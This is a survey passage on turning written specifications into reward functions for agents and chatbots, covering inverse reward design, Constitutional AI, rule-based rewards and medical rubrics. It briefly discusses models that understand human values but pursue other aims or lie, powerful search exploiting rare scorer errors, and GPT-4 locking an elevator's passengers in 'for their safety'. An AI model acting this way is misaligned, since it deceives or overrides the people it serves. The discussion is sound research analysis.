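In Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, the researchers wrote the specifications and the participants only judged the results. The specifications were for long tasks with several subtasks. In a rescue simulation, the agent was supposed to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another, and avoid hazardous zones while carrying them. In a kitchen simulation, it was supposed to chop the ingredients for a salad in a preferred order.

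The method has a language model write two reward functions. One scores the choice of the next subtask and can take the previous subtask into account. The other scores the actions within a subtask. A single, "flat" reward function depends only on the current state and action, which in the rescue simulation do not include the type of the last delivery. The example of matching lockdown rules in the north and south of a country has the same difficulty and a similar solution. When the language model had to write a flat reward, it often invented a variable for the last delivery or tried to guess the type from the agent's location.

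Qian and colleagues trained agents with both kinds of reward and discarded any that failed to complete the task. They showed videos of the rest to 30 people recruited through Prolific, 15 for each simulation. The participants read the specification and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched it, without knowing which kind of reward the agent had been trained with.

| Specification | Flat reward | Two-level reward |
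|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type of supply first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
| Rescue: overall match | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Kitchen: chop in the preferred order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The ratings for avoiding hazards were similar. The kitchen result is the fairest comparison because a flat reward could have expressed the chopping order, though only one did so correctly. The two-level method had another advantage, since its prompts separated instructions about subtasks from instructions about actions, while the flat prompts combined them. A stakeholder might not make that separation without help.

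The study also gives some evidence that people can recognise behaviour that fits a text. The researchers used reward functions they had written themselves to score how well the agents followed the specifications. In the rescue simulation, 77% of the agents trained with two-level rewards got the maximum score for finishing one type of supply first, and the same share got a perfect rating for it from every participant. In the kitchen, the participants were stricter: 93% of these agents got the maximum score, but only 71% got perfect ratings. These instructions were easy to check on video, though. Someone watching a single lockdown simulation could hardly tell whether it had struck the right balance between critical cases and restrictions.

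### What the studies asked of people

| Study | Participants | What they supplied | Source of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rani and colleagues | 15 in the main test, 20 in follow-ups | Goal lists and tables of rewards | Researchers' video |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Freelancers | Free requests after watching the robot | Their own wishes |
| Abi Nader and colleagues | 15 non-experts and 12 expert users | Speech with physical corrections | Researchers' demonstration |
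| *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* | 12 people, five of them novices | Typed corrections | Researchers' preferred path |
| Qian and colleagues | 30 non-experts | Ratings of videos | Researchers' written specification |

Correcting behaviour is much easier than specifying it from scratch, because the existing reward covers everything the person leaves out. Srivastava and colleagues started each sequence from the simulator's own reward function. A request to slow down works because the reward for moving the ball is already in place, and the person has just seen that the robot is too fast. An official writing the first description of a lockdown policy has no earlier reward to rely on and no behaviour to react to.

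Only Rani and colleagues asked people to specify a whole task, and their participants never faced the hardest part, which is deciding how much of one good thing to give up for another. The behaviour in the video satisfied every requirement at once. A participant could assign 50 or 500 to delivering the suitcase and usually get the same result. By contrast, with the lockdown reward, a 15% error in the weight on critical cases reversed a ranking.

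It also matters who chose the target. When the researchers chose it, participants had to express a goal that was already precise. The researchers could then measure error exactly, but participants didn't have to decide what they wanted. The freelancers working with ROSETTA did have to decide, so the only evidence that the robot had understood them was their own satisfaction. None of the five systems included questions to help people decide, though some other systems do.

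None of these five studies had clinicians, planners or engineers write a full objective and then trained an agent on it. The expert users in Abi Nader and colleagues' study taught a robot arm a path that the researchers had chosen. Domain experts might do much better than the participants in these studies. A diabetes specialist would probably state the glucose range that the realistic insulin text leaves out, and might know why lows are more dangerous than highs. But specialists may omit what everyone in their profession takes for granted. In the study by Booth and colleagues, reinforcement learning experts often wrote faulty rewards even for a toy task.

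A direct test would be fairly simple to design. Without seeing any reward function, health officials could fill in the template that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave to a language model, then rank simulated pandemics. Researchers could compute the TAC between each official's ranking and the reward written from that official's text. They could also train an agent on that reward and see whether the official accepts the agent's behavior.

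## Can the reader fill in what the writer leaves out?

People leave most of what they want unsaid because they expect the listener to know it already. Someone who asks a colleague to fetch coffee, for example, doesn't add that nobody should get hurt. If a language model, or the agent itself, could fill in what was left unsaid, a stakeholder's description would not have to be complete. Researchers have tried to build such a reader by having it draw on how the person phrased the request, which situations they had in mind, and how they have arranged the world around them.

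### What a choice of words reveals

If Alice says she ate some of the cookies, her listener concludes that she left a few, because otherwise she would have said "all". *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) applies this kind of reasoning to preferences. In its example, a traveller tells a booking assistant "I'd like the JetBlue flight", and that flight is also expensive. The assistant can satisfy the request by booking it, but to book the next trip on its own, it also needs the traveller's reason for wanting that flight.

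Their method works backwards from a model of how people talk. It assumes that a person chooses words partly to pick out a flight and partly to describe what they like:

s = α × a + (1 − α) × d

Here s is the probability that someone with a given preference uses a given phrase, a is the probability that they would use it just to identify the flight, and d is the probability that they would use it to describe their preference. α, which Lin and colleagues set to 0.5, measures how much the speaker cares about the current booking alone.

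Suppose the traveller either likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights, and the assistant starts by giving each a probability of 0.5. Both preferences lead to the same flight, so the choice of flight alone teaches the assistant nothing. "The JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" identify it equally well, so a is 0.5 in both cases. But someone who likes JetBlue would describe that preference by naming the airline, so d might be 0.9 for them and 0.1 for someone who likes expensive flights. That makes s equal to 0.7 and 0.3. Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities in the light of new evidence, then gives

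P(likes JetBlue) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7

If the traveller uses the same phrase in a second situation like this one, the probability rises to about 0.84.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on a booking game between pairs of online workers. One worker received a random set of weights for eight flight features and described the flight they wanted from each set of three. The method estimated the weights from these messages, and the researchers checked how often the estimate picked the best of three new flights. It did so 59.1% of the time, compared with 52.8% for a version that learned only from which flight the person meant. Guessing would give 33%, and knowing three of the eight weights exactly would give 60.2%. The random weights made the test harder, because common sense about travellers could not help. But the researchers tested on the games in which the two workers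 had communicated best.

The method is much less useful for trade-offs. Suppose the assistant must now infer whether JetBlue is worth an extra $150 or an extra $400 to the traveller, and the flight they asked for cost $100 more than the alternative. A traveller of either kind would have chosen that flight and called it "the JetBlue flight". The phrase is equally probable in both cases, so Bayes' rule leaves the assistant's initial probabilities unchanged. Lin and colleagues found that some workers' trade-offs between features remained ambiguous even though those workers tried to describe as much of their preferences as they could.

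### Instructions and descriptions

A stakeholder can say what to do now or explain what matters in general. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) call the first an instruction and the second a description, and ask when each is more useful. Their setting is mushroom picking, where a mushroom's value depends on its colour and pattern. A stakeholder could give an instruction such as "Take the spotted red one" or a description such as "Blue is worth −2".

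In the simulations, instructions were best when the listener would visit only the patch of mushrooms that the speaker could see, but descriptions became better as the number of unseen patches grew. With enough unseen patches, the best thing to say was about green mushrooms even though the visible patch had none, because colour mattered most elsewhere. An agent that manages a pandemic for 192 days will also face many situations its stakeholders can't see in advance, so they mostly have to give descriptions rather than instructions.

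People adapt to this without training in the theory. Ninety-nine participants each advised 28 imaginary tourists, choosing one message per tourist from a menu. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch and descriptions when there were more patches to come. Sumers and colleagues then measured how well different listeners learned from these messages, using the average value of the mushrooms they would pick in unseen patches. A listener that took each message literally averaged 0.79. One that also inferred how far ahead the speaker was thinking averaged 0.94, while perfect knowledge of the values would give 1.75. Most of the improvement came from instructions. For example, "Take the spotted red one" literally refers to only one mushroom, but it also suggests that spots are good.

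These participants had an advantage over a real stakeholder because they had learned the exact values beforehand and could use the menus to state a number for a feature. In that respect, their descriptions resemble the privileged texts more than the realistic ones.

This kind of inference also depends on a correct model of the speaker. Listeners that assumed a fixed number of future patches did worse, at 0.83 and 0.91. The realistic lockdown text could cause a more serious error, because a reader who assumes repetition signals importance would give policy consistency far too much weight.

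### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the agent should treat the stated reward as evidence about what the designer wants and trust it only in those situations.

Their example is Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to reach a target quickly, keeping to dirt paths where possible and off the grass. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function doesn't account for it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

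The proposed method considers many candidates for the true reward. For each one, it asks how good the behaviour produced by Alice's stated reward would be in the environment she had in mind. In simplified form, the probability of a candidate with weights w is

P(w) × e^(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the candidate's probability before Alice stated anything, and β measures how competent a designer she is. The list φ holds the feature totals that her stated reward leads to in her environment, such as the number of steps on dirt and on grass, and w·φ is their weighted sum. Z(w) adjusts for how well other stated rewards would have done. Alice's environment had no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero and adds nothing to w·φ, whatever its weight. Her stated reward therefore doesn't change the relative probability of a reward that forbids lava and one that ignores it.

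The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. Suppose each step scores −1, the direct route takes six steps, two of them over lava, and the way round takes ten. Each lava step also adds −10, 0 or +10, with equal probability. The lava adds zero on average, so a robot that maximises average return takes the direct route, which averages −6, over the way round, which scores −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot judge each route by its lowest return under any plausible reward. That is −26 for the direct route, so the robot goes round.

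In their simulations, robots that planned this way entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. This also held when the robot had no lava sensor and worked from raw measurements of the terrain. The method did worse when the designer first passed the measurements through a program that sorted all terrain into dirt, grass and target, because the program labelled lava as one of the three. No real designers took part, and the researchers chose the stated rewards themselves or drew them at random.

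Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot following the cautious rule will avoid everything unfamiliar, even a pot of gold. They expected that using the uncertainty to ask the designer follow-up questions would work better, an idea that *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops.

Caution is also hard to define when two goods compete. An agent can safely avoid lava by staying on known ground, but neither lockdown stage in the earlier comparison is clearly the safe one. The worst-case rule favors whichever concern has the uncertain weight. Under that rule, a planner unsure whether the health weight is 10 or 20 would choose the stricter stage, while one unsure whether the lockdown weight is 0.1 or 0.2 would choose the looser stage.

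### Preferences in the state of the world

A visitor who enters a room and finds a tall house of cards will walk carefully around it, even if they have never seen one before. *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (Lindner and Shah, 2021) uses this example to introduce another source of information. Someone must have put effort into building the house of cards, and they probably wouldn't have done so unless they cared about it.

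*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this reasoning into an algorithm. In the paper's main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot considers what Alice might have done in the room before it arrived, and which preferences would have led her to leave the room as it is.

Suppose she has crossed the room 20 times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would have had a 10% chance of breaking it on each crossing. If she didn't care, the probability that the vase survived would be 0.9^20, or about 0.12. If she cared and walked around it, it would certainly have survived. If the robot starts from even odds, seeing the vase intact raises the probability that she cares to 1 / (1 + 0.12), or about 0.89. The carpet would look the same whatever she thought of carpets, so the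 robot can learn little from it.

This information covers the wishes that people forget to write down because the world already satisfies them. A simpler remedy is to penalise the robot for changing anything, but that also stops it from making changes people want. In one test, the robot received no stated reward and saw a basket with two apples beside some apple trees. The algorithm inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, so the robot went on picking them, while robots penalised for change did nothing useful.

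The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route that Alice would have taken. She would not have broken it even if she didn't care about it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she did, and the robot walked through it. In another test, a battery was missing and a toy train was running. The algorithm inferred both that Alice wanted the train to run and that she disliked batteries, since either preference would explain the scene. The robot behaved correctly in this test, but the second inference could cause trouble in a house where people want to keep spare batteries.

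These were small grid worlds in which the robot knew all the rules and the researchers had chosen the features. Lindner and Shah describe a later version that learns to simulate the past in more complex environments. It learned roughly how to balance a simulated robot called Cheetah on its front leg from a single snapshot of the robot doing so, though the robot's head sometimes touched the ground. The paper behind their article, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), concludes that information from such snapshots can reduce the need for human supervision but cannot replace it completely.

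The state of the world may conflict with what a person asks for. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) gives the example of a messy room. The mess suggests that Alice doesn't care about tidiness, but she has just asked the robot to tidy up. The paper's algorithm adds the inferred reward to the stated reward multiplied by a number, which the researchers tuned for the experiments. That number sets the trade-off between tidying the room and leaving it undisturbed, and the robot can't infer it from the room or the request.

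This method is poorly suited to public policy. Before a new disease appears, nobody has arranged the world to suit their preferences about it. Even a long record, such as a history of hospital budgets, reflects laws, shortages and compromises between many people. An algorithm that treated the record as one person's wishes would infer that people wanted outcomes they had to accept.

### Why contracts stay incomplete

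Lawyers and economists have studied a similar problem for decades, because an employer who writes a contract has to tell someone else what to do. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a complete contract, which would state what the worker receives for every action in every situation. Nobody writes such contracts. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

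Some reasons for leaving things out would apply to any stakeholder who writes a specification. People cannot foresee every situation, and working through the ones they do foresee takes time. Some conditions are hard to describe clearly or to check afterwards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every possible answer to every possible input.

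Contracts that leave things out still work because the written terms are only part of the agreement. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker paid for each box carried across a room, under a contract that doesn't mention vases. If a vase is in the way, the worker walks around it. Courts, customers and the worker would all consider breaking it wrong, so the contract contains an implied term against it. A robot whose reward function contained only the written terms would ignore the vase.

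This supports the hope that a language model can fill in what the writer leaves out, since its training text includes a great deal about what people consider wrong. But the worker knows more than "don't break things." Nobody would mind a broken vase if the boxes held medical equipment for patients in urgent need, though those patients might mind very much if the vase were sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore doubt that designers could build a fixed set of norms into a machine. They want machines that can predict how a particular community would judge an action in context.

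They also distinguish learning a community's norms from learning what one person prefers. Norms rule out conduct that the community would punish, but they usually leave many acceptable choices. No norm determines whether a traveller should pay $200 extra for a favourite airline. Two health officials can weigh infections against school closures differently without either violating a norm. A reader who knew the norms perfectly would know that both officials' policies are acceptable, but not which one the official who wrote the text prefers.

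A more detailed description can lead to worse behavior if it adds detail only where detail is easy to give. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economic research on jobs that combine easily measured tasks with hard-to-measure ones. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can be better. By the same reasoning, a description that gives an exact reward for speed but only a vague wish for considerate driving may produce less considerate driving than one that is vague about both.

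People also leave contracts incomplete on purpose. They may expect to renegotiate when they know more, or rely on a court to fill the gaps. A stakeholder could likewise leave a reward description incomplete, as long as someone watches how the agent behaves and can still change its reward.

### What language models changed

Most of this work predates language models that could discuss ethics. Their arrival revived an older dispute about whether anyone could specify human values for a machine.

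*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, that resets time until a specified outcome occurs. Someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building uses it to get her far away from the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body clear. The user could add that she must be alive, but she might still survive with terrible injuries. Each correction rules out one bad outcome and leaves others, because what the user wants depends on nearly everything they value. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only when made to a genie that already shares those values, to which one could say "I wish for you to do what I should wish for".

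In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Barnett asked what follows when a machine, unlike the Outcome Pump, understands its user. GPT-4 seemed to follow people's directions and respect moral limits fairly well, and he argued that MIRI's researchers should count this as progress on a problem they had described as hard.

His argument rests on people being able to ask GPT-4 whether an outcome is good and get an open answer that is about as reliable as an ordinary person's. Understanding alone would not be enough, he points out, because a machine that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent. In effect, people now have a function that scores outcomes. If so, nobody has to write human values into an agent line by line. It would be enough to make the agent maximise the score, which is a short instruction however complicated the scoring is.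 Systems that use a language model to grade an agent's runs, such as that of Kwon and colleagues, already do this on a small scale.

Yudkowsky replies that this misreads the old worry. In a note added to the 2007 essay, he denies that he or MIRI expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble understanding human values. He writes that the essay is about how complex those values are, which matters because people would have to build them into a machine's goals. A model can answer every question about ethics correctly even though its training has given it other aims, just as a swindler may understand honesty better than most people do. On this view, even a perfect scoring function would not solve the problem, because nobody knows how to make a powerful system reliably care about what the function measures.

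Another objection is that the scoring function itself can make rare errors, which matter more when a system searches more plans. Suppose one in 10,000 plans is harmful but the function approves it. Someone who considers ten plans will almost never encounter such a plan. A system that searches a million will encounter about a hundred, and it will choose one of them if the error gives that plan the highest score. A function as reliable as an ordinary person may therefore be good enough for advice but unsafe as the target of a powerful search.

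Barnett has since clarified that he was claiming only that specifying values now looks easier than MIRI's writings suggested, not that MIRI thought machines would fail to understand human values. In his view, the difficulty of making a machine care about those values doesn't refute this claim. He has also proposed a test. If someone builds a household robot that cleans well, breaks no vases, respects ordinary moral norms and allows people to switch it off, he thinks observers should agree that a substantial part of the original problem has been solved. His critics answer that such a robot's good behaviour would reveal little about a far more capable system. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what MIRI's researchers meant in their older writings.

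Barnett's narrower point is more relevant to a stakeholder who has to write a text, and it is largely convincing where people agree. The stakeholder doesn't need to tell a current model that a patient's death is worse than a high insulin bill. But eliciting that knowledge takes some care. On the health-based insulin task of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, Gemini 3 came much closer to the hidden reward when it judged pairs of outcomes than when it wrote the formula directly from the same text.

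Where people differ, it is not enough for a model to be as reliable as an ordinary person. A model asked whether one more week of school closures is worth a given number of avoided infections will give an answer, and a search can use that answer as a score. If the official would have answered differently, the model cannot detect this from a text that doesn't specify how to weigh closures against infections.

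## How are written specifications used to train language models?

Companies that build chatbots already use written specifications as a source of reward. The chatbot's answer is the trajectory, which a reward function scores. No sensor measures whether an answer is honest, kind or safe, so a second language model, the judge, assesses the answer against the specification. The specification may be a list of general principles, a set of detailed rules or a checklist for a single question.

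### Principles for labelling pairs

*Constitutional AI* (2022) introduced a method from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude chatbots. It replaced people's judgements about harm with a short list of principles, called a constitution. One principle tells the judge to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person would more likely say". He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, describe the training in two phases:

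1. A model trained only to be helpful answers requests that invite harm. A copy of it criticises each answer in the light of a principle drawn at random, and the first model revises the answer. After several rounds, each with a new principle, the developers train a new model on the revisions and on a selection of helpful conversations.
2. The new model writes pairs of answers. A judge picks the answer in each pair that better follows a randomly drawn principle, and these preference labels then drive reinforcement learning.

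The developers can change the objective by editing the list, without collecting new labels from people. But the list doesn't specify how to weigh the principles against each other, so the random draw determines the weights by accident. Suppose the judge is comparing a cautious refusal with a full answer, and three of four principles favour the refusal while the fourth favours the full answer. If the judge draws each principle equally often, 75% of the labels on such pairs favour refusal. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward for refusals is then higher by ln(0.75 / 0.25), or about 1.1. Adding a second principle that favours full answers would reduce this difference to ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.4. A writer who states one concern in several ways therefore gives it more weight, perhaps without meaning to.

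### Rules scored one by one

A principle such as "choose the response that is less harmful" leaves the judge to decide what counts as harm. Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI wanted more control over the company's chatbots (*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, 2024). Vague instructions had also caused problems with human labellers. In one experiment, some favoured answers about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users elsewhere.

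One method breaks a policy into propositions, short statements that are true or false of an answer, such as "contains a short apology". A judge estimates the probability that each one is true. Rules then sort combinations of propositions into classes. For example, when the chatbot should refuse a request, a non-judgmental refusal is ideal, a judgmental refusal is less good, and complying is unacceptable.

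Suppose the judge gives a probability of 0.9 that an answer refuses, 0.2 that it is judgmental and 0.1 that it complies. Multiplying the relevant probabilities gives 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648 for the ideal class, 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.162 for the less good class and 0.1 for the unacceptable one. Dividing each by their sum gives about 0.71, 0.18 and 0.11. These class probabilities and the probabilities of single propositions are the reward features φ, and the total reward is

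R = H + w₁ × φ₁ + w₂ × φ₂ + …

where H is the score from a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness. Nobody has to choose the weights w by hand. A language model writes ideal, flawed and unacceptable answers to the same request, and a fitting procedure finds weights that rank them in the order the policy requires. The policy's writers only have to say which kinds of answer are better, as people do when they label trajectories.

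Mu and colleagues report an F1 score of 97.1 for training with rules, compared with 91.7 for training on human safety labels and 95.8 for training on helpfulness alone. The score combines safety and usefulness, and a low value on either pulls it down. For example, a chatbot that was always safe but useful on only 85% of harmless requests would get 91.9. The rules made the chatbot about as safe as the human labels did, and it refused far fewer harmless requests.

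The result depended on the judge's ability. On 518 answers that the researchers had labelled by hand, the largest judge assessed 93.6% of propositions correctly and the smallest 43.8%. The result also depended on a finished policy. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed which requests are unsafe and how the chatbot should respond to each kind. Specialists then have to define 18 to 23 features for each type of response.

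### A checklist for each question

A program can check the final answer to a mathematics problem, but not the quality of medical advice. For questions of the second kind, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a model on rubrics written separately for each question. (As the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes, rubrics can help in mathematics as well, by penalising bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.) The reward for an answer is

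r = (w₁ × c₁ + w₂ × c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it does not.

One of their questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 mEq (milliequivalents). The reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. Suppose one invented answer recommends the full 780 mEq and shows the calculation, but gives no warning. A second recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but shows no calculation.

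| Criterion | Weight in training | Weight printed with the rubric | Full dose with calculation | Safe dose without calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula | 1.0 | 5 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends about 150 mEq | 1.0 | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains why the correction is partial | 0.7 | 4 | Not met | Met |
| Shows the steps | 0.7 | 3 | Met | Not met |
| Uses the patient's data | 0.7 | 3 | Met | Not met |
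| Interprets the acid measurement | 0.3 | 2 | Not met | Not met |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | 0.9 | −1 if missing | Not met | Met |

The training weights come from labels such as "Essential" and "Optional" and add up to 5.3. With these weights, the full dose gets 2.4 / 5.3 = 0.45 and the safe dose gets 2.6 / 5.3 = 0.49. With the printed weights, which add up to 21, the full dose gets 10 / 21 = 0.48 and the safe dose gets 9 / 21 = 0.43. The designer's choice of weights therefore determines whether the same criteria rank the full dose, which is the dangerous answer, second or first.

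The score also depends on how strictly the judge reads the criteria. The criterion about steps includes noting the adjusted dose, which the full-dose answer does not do. A strict judge would mark that criterion as not met, and the answer's score would fall to about 0.32 with the training weights and 0.33 with the printed ones.

During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, a judge (GPT-4o mini) scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Gunjal and colleagues also gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for a single rating from 1 to 10. This method gave the best results overall, although it leaves the trade-offs between criteria to the judge instead of making them explicit in a formula. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, it scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training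 on a judge's rating without a rubric. A fixed checklist for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each one.

On average, the weights mattered less than the bicarbonate example might suggest. Models trained with complete rubrics scored 37.2% on a subset of HealthBench, compared with 38.8% when the importance labels were removed and 34.9% when only the essential criteria were kept. Leaving out criteria therefore lowered the score, while leaving out the labels did not. The weights can still decide between a safe and a dangerous answer on individual questions, which an average over 1,000 conversations can hide.

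### Who writes the rubrics?

Gunjal and colleagues needed rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, so they had language models write them. The researchers usually gave the models a reference answer written by an expert or a stronger model. As with a privileged description, this gave the models an advantage, because they could copy the content of a good answer into the criteria. For HealthBench, the researchers could also train on the physicians' rubrics and compare the results.

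| Source of the reward | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating, with no rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Judge's comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Training with the physicians' rubrics led to a slightly lower score than training with model-written rubrics that drew on a reference answer, even though the test graded answers with rubrics from the same source as the physicians', which should have given them an advantage. When the model-written rubrics did not draw on a reference answer, the score was 3.9 points lower. The size of this drop depends on which model writes the rubrics. In a related test, GPT-4o wrote rubrics without reference answers, and the trained model scored 34.2%, close to the result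 with the physicians' rubrics.

A reference answer can also distort a rubric. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which learns rubrics from examples of expert writing, describes rubrics whose author could see the human-written passage that a model was supposed to produce. Such rubrics bias scores towards the human version and may reward resemblance to it even when a different text would be just as good.

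*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap between human-written and model-written rubrics. It contains 1,147 pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. For each pair, two annotators wrote yes-or-no criteria from the instruction alone, without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged the two sets into one rubric. Model judges that wrote their own rubrics picked the better answer about 58% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. With the human-written rubrics, accuracy was 27 percentage points higher. Generating more model-written rubrics brought diminishing returns.

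The models were good at checking an instruction's explicit requirements but often missed the implied ones. For example, an instruction to plan a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes. Writers therefore can't fully rely on a language model to fill in what they leave out, because a model that can state that elderly people need rests may still not list them as a criterion.

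The gap is probably smaller than 27 points in ordinary use. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues kept only difficult pairs, such as those in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, or in which judge models had reasoned badly. GPT-4o mini scored 40.2% without a rubric, worse than guessing, so these pairs were unusually misleading for models. Gunjal and colleagues instead measured the quality of a trained model. Training averages over thousands of rubrics, so it may still work when many of them are flawed.

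In safety training, *RUBAS* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human-revised versions, using 200 training examples. Scores followed broadly similar patterns, but the revised rubrics were generally stricter. The paper suggests that the revisions mainly corrected criteria that were too permissive or underspecified.

*Writer-R1* (2026) provides a counterexample from open-ended writing. Six models revised their texts using either human-curated or model-written criteria as feedback. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's texts scored 0.864 with criteria from a small model trained to write them and 0.838 with the human-curated ones, but LongCat-Flash-Chat's texts scored highest with the human-curated criteria. A model gave these scores, so they may partly reflect preferences it shares with the models that wrote the criteria.

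Experts can also improve the questions. A model learns little from a question if all its answers pass or all of them fail, because every answer then earns the same reward. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) describes annotators who tested their questions and rubrics on strong models and adjusted the difficulty. The paper argues that expert rubrics train models more efficiently for reasons like this, but calls its comparison with model-written rubrics suggestive, because the models and training methods also differed. In *Autorubric* (2026), training on expert-curated criteria raised the average score on 81 requests from 0.756 to 0.795. The researchers used the same 81 requests to choose the best version of the model, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new requests.

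The HealthBench physicians come closer to being stakeholders than the writers in most of these studies. Their task was easier than that of a health official describing a lockdown policy, because they judged one conversation at a time and did not have to foresee every situation. But this approach requires a rubric for each question, so someone has to write thousands of them or trust a model to do it.

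Comparing sample answers may be a better way to check a rubric than reading the rubric itself. In *Rubrics on Trial* (2026), two language models were more accurate at identifying the better of two rubrics when they compared answers written to satisfy each rubric than when they compared the rubrics. If the same is true of people, a physician could review a model-written rubric by reading two sample answers.

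### Do judges read the same rule alike?

He et al. put GPT-4 in charge of an imaginary elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. A passenger told GPT-4 that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the elevator for their safety. It later released them, reasoning that keeping them there might now do more harm than good, a decision the same law can also support.

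To measure such ambiguity, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which the company updated in January 2026. Five openly available models judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, the models disagreed in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that an answer must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they disagreed in more than 85%.

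These figures probably overstate the disagreement that arises in training. Anthropic's original principles were for choosing the better of two answers, but the researchers turned them into absolute requirements. A judge can often tell which of two answers shows more concern for humanity, but not whether a single answer, such as a cake recipe, shows enough. Many conversations also have little to do with the rule, so some judges may have disagreed only about whether it applied.

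Courts face a similar problem when they apply a statute, and have developed conventions for interpreting it. For instance, a court may stick closely to the wording or read it broadly in light of its purpose. He et al. wrote 12 such strategies into prompts and tested them on the five rules the model judges disagreed on most. Telling all the model judges to use the same strategy usually brought their verdicts closer together, but how much it helped depended on the rule and the strategy.

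The researchers also tried rewording rules. They measured disagreement with entropy, which for verdicts of "complies" and "does not comply" is

H = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂ (1 − p)

where p is the share of readings under which the answer complies. If all 12 strategies lead to the same verdict, H is 0, and if they split evenly, it is 1. One dissenting reading out of 12 gives about 0.41. That was the average for the rule that an answer must "minimize overall threats to humanity". A version that requires the answer to prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm lowered the average to 0.033.

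A revised rule can produce more agreement because it requires less. One original rule, which required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, had an average entropy of 0.265. The revised rule only forbids answers that promote or condone them, and its entropy was 0.027. A cake recipe, for example, arguably breaks the original rule but clearly meets the revised one. Most of the seven people who reviewed the revisions saw no substantial change in meaning, but someone who wanted the chatbot to speak out against torture would lose that requirement. He et al. acknowledge that their procedure makes readings more consistent but does not guarantee that they match what the rule's author intended.

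The wording of a rubric may also affect the judge's verdicts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a predictor given only the rubric's text, without the answer, can guess the verdict better than chance. Some of this predictability may be harmless, since most answers will meet an easy criterion. The paper does not establish that the wording causes the verdicts, but it recommends testing how sensitive verdicts are to wording.

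### Testing OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, with general principles, specific rules and worked examples. It leaves some cases to the model's judgement. Under the principle of respecting "the letter and spirit of instructions", the assistant should act as a conscientious employee would, and may politely push back when a request seems to go against the user's interests.

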